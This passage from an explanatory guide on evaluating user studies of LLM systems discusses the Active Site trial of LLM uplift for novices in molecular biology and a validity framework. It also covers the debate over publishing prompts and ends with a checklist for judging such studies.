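with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. LLMs could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result. Two more successes in the LLM group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

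The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

The same counts are more informative as a difference in percentage points. The interval for that difference runs from about 10 points worse with LLMs to 7 points better. This excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected, but not a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large absolute increase in the share of novices who succeed, but weak evidence against a large relative increase. Someone assessing the risk of misuse should decide which kind of increase matters before looking at the result.

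Some results suggest that LLMs helped with parts of the work. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the steps aren't independent, because the same people take them and must pass the early ones to reach the later ones. A few unusually capable people in one group could put it ahead at almost every step. A lead this consistent is therefore more likely to occur by chance than if each step were a separate coin flip, when it would happen about once in 180,000 trials.

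After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) They put the probability that LLMs help at all on such a task at 85.5%, so a modest benefit is more likely than not but far from certain.

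On one task, 69% of the LLM group and 55% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). The test was one-sided, meaning it looked only for a benefit; a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025), but this comparison may be biased because attendance could depend on how well the work was going. Hong and colleagues write that LLM access improved performance on this task, which is a stronger claim than their main analysis supports.

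### Why the models didn't help more

LLMs had already beaten experts on written biology tests, so many people expected a larger effect. One explanation is that participants had not learned to use the models well. They had four hours of general training, and some hardly used the models at all. One of the researchers, writing for METR about the trial, notes that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. If users improve with practice, the trial underestimates what the same models could later help people do.

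However, people who used the LLMs more were not clearly more successful on the one task the researchers checked. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, and people who use a model more aren't necessarily better at using it.

Another explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation. The low success rates may also mean that eight weeks was too short for either group.

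The newest analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), attributes more of the lack of uplift to the models. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined participants' conversations and notebooks, focusing on a step that people could do entirely at a computer, choosing materials and a method for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen the right materials. But many had requested several options, only some of them right, and just 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt.

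Of the 29 people who were in a position to succeed in the hands-on part, 12 (41%) completed the task. If 56 had been in that position, the success rate would have been 21%. Hands-on skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, although those who chose wrongly might also have failed later for other reasons.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models handle poorly worded questions better and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find more benefit. That is plausible, but better advice at one step doesn't guarantee that more people would finish. These explanations can all be partly true, since a novice who words a question badly is also less likely to notice a wrong answer.

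### How far a result reaches

Most participants in the trial were undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers can benefit more from LLMs because they recognize wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about experts. Similarly, the 48 volunteers in the invented study may not represent customers who read technical reports every day.

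Results can also change with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with LLMs to novices with only the internet on tasks done at a computer, and found that the LLMs helped significantly. "LLMs don't help novices with biology" would therefore be a poor summary of the Active Site trial. Similarly, one expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that in misuse research, finding no benefit on one route to a harmful goal doesn't rule out a benefit on untested routes.

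The choice of model also limits how far the result generalizes. Participants in the trial began with models from mid-2025 and gained access to two newer ones near the end, so the result describes a changing set of models. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but they have to recruit new people to repeat a user study.

By then, people may also have become more skilled with AI. The expert who made the point about misuse research also complained that researchers often confuse how well people can use a model today with how well they could use it after several more years of practice. A company deciding whether to release a model may need to know how well people could use it after that practice, but a single study measures only how well they use it now.

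METR's account proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the cheaper tests in between are a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model would have been fairly easy. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which doesn't work for a model that people have already downloaded.

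### What may outlast the model

The effect of an interface feature can shrink, grow or vanish when the model behind it improves. Suppose, as in the earlier example about the assistant's error rate, that the links help only by letting readers correct its mistakes. Let $e$ be the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong. Let $c_1$ be the share of those mistakes that readers correct with links and $c_0$ the share they correct without them. The gain on 12 questions is then

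$$12e(c_1 - c_0).$$

| Invented model | $e$ | $c_1$ | $c_0$ | Gain from links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 25% | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1.0 |
| Makes fewer mistakes | 5% | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.2 |
| Marks its doubtful claims in the text | 25% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Makes mistakes that sound more convincing | 25% | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 |

The last row might describe a better model that people trust with harder questions. It makes mistakes as often as before, but readers can no longer spot them without checking the source. Links can also become more useful if a new model is better at finding the right passage.

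The company should therefore report the three quantities separately as well as the overall gain. When a new model comes out, the company can measure $e$ again without any participants and get a rough idea of whether the links still matter. Only another user study can show whether $c_1$ and $c_0$ have changed.

Observations about how people behave may stay relevant longer than scores, but the effects of that behavior can change. In the Oxford medical study, participants left symptoms out of their first message. People may still do this with a newer model, but the omission will do less harm if follow-up questions from the model cover the missing symptoms. The tasks, scoring rules and procedures can also remain useful, because later researchers can use them to repeat the comparison. The internet-only group's success rate in the Active Site trial gives future trials a reference point, at least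 until ordinary internet searches involve too much AI for the comparison to make sense.

### Five kinds of validity

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out five kinds of validity for judging which conclusions a study can support. Four come from a standard social science framework, and the fifth comes from standards for open research. The table applies them to the invented study.

| Kind of validity | Question | Answer for the invented study |
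|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the score measure what the company says it measures? | It measures how well people answer questions with the report at hand, not what they remember or understand |
| Internal | Did the links cause the difference? | Random assignment supports this, unless the versions also differed in length or speed, or people used other AI tools |
| External | For whom, and for what, does the result hold? | For readers like these 48, with this report and this model |
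| Statistical conclusion | Is there an effect, and how precisely do we know its size? | The estimate is 1.0 question, but the interval includes zero |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check the work and repeat it? | Only if the company publishes its plan, materials, data and code |

Strength in one row doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a perfectly randomized study with a poor test can reliably show whether the assistant changes test scores, but not whether it helps people.

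The fifth kind has four levels: researchers can say what they did, share the materials, have an independent party check them, and see whether others get the same result. The last level matters because analysts make different choices even with identical data. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in the social and behavioral sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. Nobody has yet shown that following the framework itself leads to better studies.

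It includes a sentence template for stating a result. The template has a place for each thing a reader needs to know:

| Part of the sentence | Invented study |
|---|---|
| People and task | 48 adults answering questions about a flood report |
| Condition | An assistant with source links |
| Outcome | Correct answers out of 12 |
| Estimate and interval | 1.0 more (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2) |
| Comparison | The same assistant without links |
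| Period | One session of about 100 minutes |
| Limits | Other readers, reports and models need further evidence |

The company could write:

> Forty-eight adults used an assistant to answer questions about a flood report in one session of about 100 minutes. Those with source links got an estimated 1.0 more answers right out of 12 (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2) than those using the same assistant without links. Further studies would have to show whether this holds for other readers, reports or models.

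The template's claim that the condition "caused" the estimated change suits the first result in this section, but it is too strong here because the interval includes zero change.

An advertisement might instead read "Source links improve comprehension by 14%." The number is correct, since 8.0 is 14% more than 7.0, but the claim treats a test score as "comprehension" and leaves out the uncertainty, who took part, and what the links were compared with. Trying to fit a claim into the template quickly reveals such gaps.

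### Whether to publish every prompt

Researchers disagree about how much of an LLM-based system a paper needs to describe. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 researchers who had written such papers in human-computer interaction (HCI), most of whom had also reviewed other people's.

The authors largely opposed a rule that every paper must include every prompt. They thought whether to include a prompt should depend on how much it matters to the paper's claims, how hard it was to write, and whether others could use it. A prompt behind a simple "summarize" button may not be worth printing. Some systems have hundreds of prompts, and one author expected that full prompts would leave reviewers "confused and overwhelmed."

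Many also aimed for what Felix Navarro and colleagues call soft reproducibility, which means that another team should be able to recreate the way people interact with the system, perhaps with a different model, but needn't get exactly the same outputs. Navarro and colleagues thought exact replication mattered more in sensitive fields such as health.

Others recommend full disclosure. A software engineering guideline recommends that researchers publish all the prompts they considered during development and include an open model for comparison. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends publishing the prompts along with the data and code. Disclosure is more important for closed models, because outsiders can't inspect the model and may have only the prompts and logs to work with.

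The interviews also suggest that authors shouldn't be the only judges of which details matter. One author recalled that a small change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop, but the paper didn't mention this. Some were reluctant to describe how they had developed their prompts because the process might look unscientific. Felix Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that authors who had bad experiences with reviewers may have been more willing to take part.

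The case for publishing the prompts is much stronger for a controlled comparison than for a paper that presents a new interface. The company claims that its two versions differ only in the links, and readers can't check this without both prompts, so the prompts are essential even by the authors' standard. The company can put the differing lines in the main text and the complete prompts in an appendix, which takes almost no effort and doesn't overwhelm readers.

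In guidelines developed from the interviews, Felix Navarro and colleagues ask researchers to include the model's exact name and version, a diagram or example showing how it fits into the system, and examples of typical failures, along with the account of prompt refinement and the small technical test described earlier.

They also advise authors to explain why the system needs an LLM, to avoid stressing AI in the title when it isn't the main point, and to consider whether a better model would make the contribution obsolete. Fourteen of the interviewees felt that papers now had to include a technical test as well as a user study. Some objected when reviewers demanded a technical test regardless of what the paper claimed, and one interviewee had to spend about $20,000 on a comparison to get a paper accepted.

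### A checklist for judging a study

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| What did the comparison group use? | Treating a win over a weak alternative as a win over current tools |
| Do the versions differ in anything besides the feature, such as model, speed or answer length? | Giving the feature credit for another change |
| Did chance decide who got which version? | Mistaking a difference between people for an effect |
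| If people used both versions, could the first have changed how they used the second? | Ignoring carryover |
| Could participants paste in the task and copy the answer? | Testing the model instead of its use by people |
| Did raters know which version people had used? | Letting raters' expectations affect the scores |
| Did the researchers name the main outcome in advance? | Picking the best of many results |
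| Does the analysis treat several answers from one person as independent? | Reporting too narrow an interval |
| Does the main analysis keep people in their assigned groups, and how many left each group? | Comparing groups that are no longer alike |
| Did the researchers check whether people used other AI tools? | Underestimating the benefit because the control group had AI too |
| Does the interval exclude the smallest useful gain? | Reading an inconclusive result as "no effect" |
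| Does the conclusion go beyond the people and tasks in the study? | Generalizing too far |
| Which model version did people use, and when? | Applying an old result to a different model |
| Can outsiders see the prompts, scoring rules, data and code? | Accepting mistakes that nobody could have found |
| Who paid for the study, and who decided what to publish? | Overlooking a sponsor's influence on the results |
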